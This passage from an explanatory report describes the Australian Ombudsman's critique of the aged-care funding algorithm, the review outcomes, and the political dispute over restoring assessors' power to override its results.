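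According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, Anderson also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This matters for the override too, because an assessor's judgment is a useful check on the algorithm only if the assessor is qualified.

#### Reviews and the fight over an override

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by April 2026. Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people and their families, gave these outcomes for 541 reviews:

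| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Result upheld | 92 |
| Result varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The reviewers changed 59 per cent of the results on which they made a decision, so many people had a valid complaint. But the rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of all assessments, because people with strong cases were probably more likely to persist, as with the Robodebt appeals.

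A right of appeal may not help when the assessor entered every answer correctly but the algorithm gave one of them too little weight. The Administrative Review Tribunal generally has the same powers as the official whose decision it reviews. If the law requires that official to accept the algorithm's result, the tribunal presumably has to accept it too. This is close to the "grey hole" that Carney and van Toorn described, in which people can appeal against a decision but not the tool that produced it.

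In this respect the aged-care rules are stricter than Robodebt's. DHS used averaging without legal authority, so a tribunal member could reject it, whereas the government wrote the aged-care algorithm's role into law.

The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, including one for a new law to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" that recommendation, neither accepting nor rejecting it, and pointed instead to a narrower process for referring complex cases.

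By then the government had already made a partial concession. In mid-2026 it announced that assessors would be able to refer to the department any results they thought were wrong. The System Governor, the official in charge of the aged-care system, would have the final say. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed this as a return of the "human element". Anderson doubted that the change was enough. The government expected a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, more than a year after the override ended.

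An opposition bill from Senator Anne Ruston would go further, giving assessors back their discretion and requiring notices to explain how the department had used the tool. It would also let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment, according to HelloCare (2026). Aged Care Insite reported that the bill passed the Senate, but the government then moved to shut down debate on it.

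Ruston's proposal has an advantage over the government's because it covers people the algorithm has already assessed. A referral process that starts in 2027 may not help someone who received too little funding in 2025 and does not know that the assessor disagreed with the result.

In November 2026 a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to restore the override (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government has ordered an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027. Until the rules change, assessors must keep accepting results they believe are wrong.
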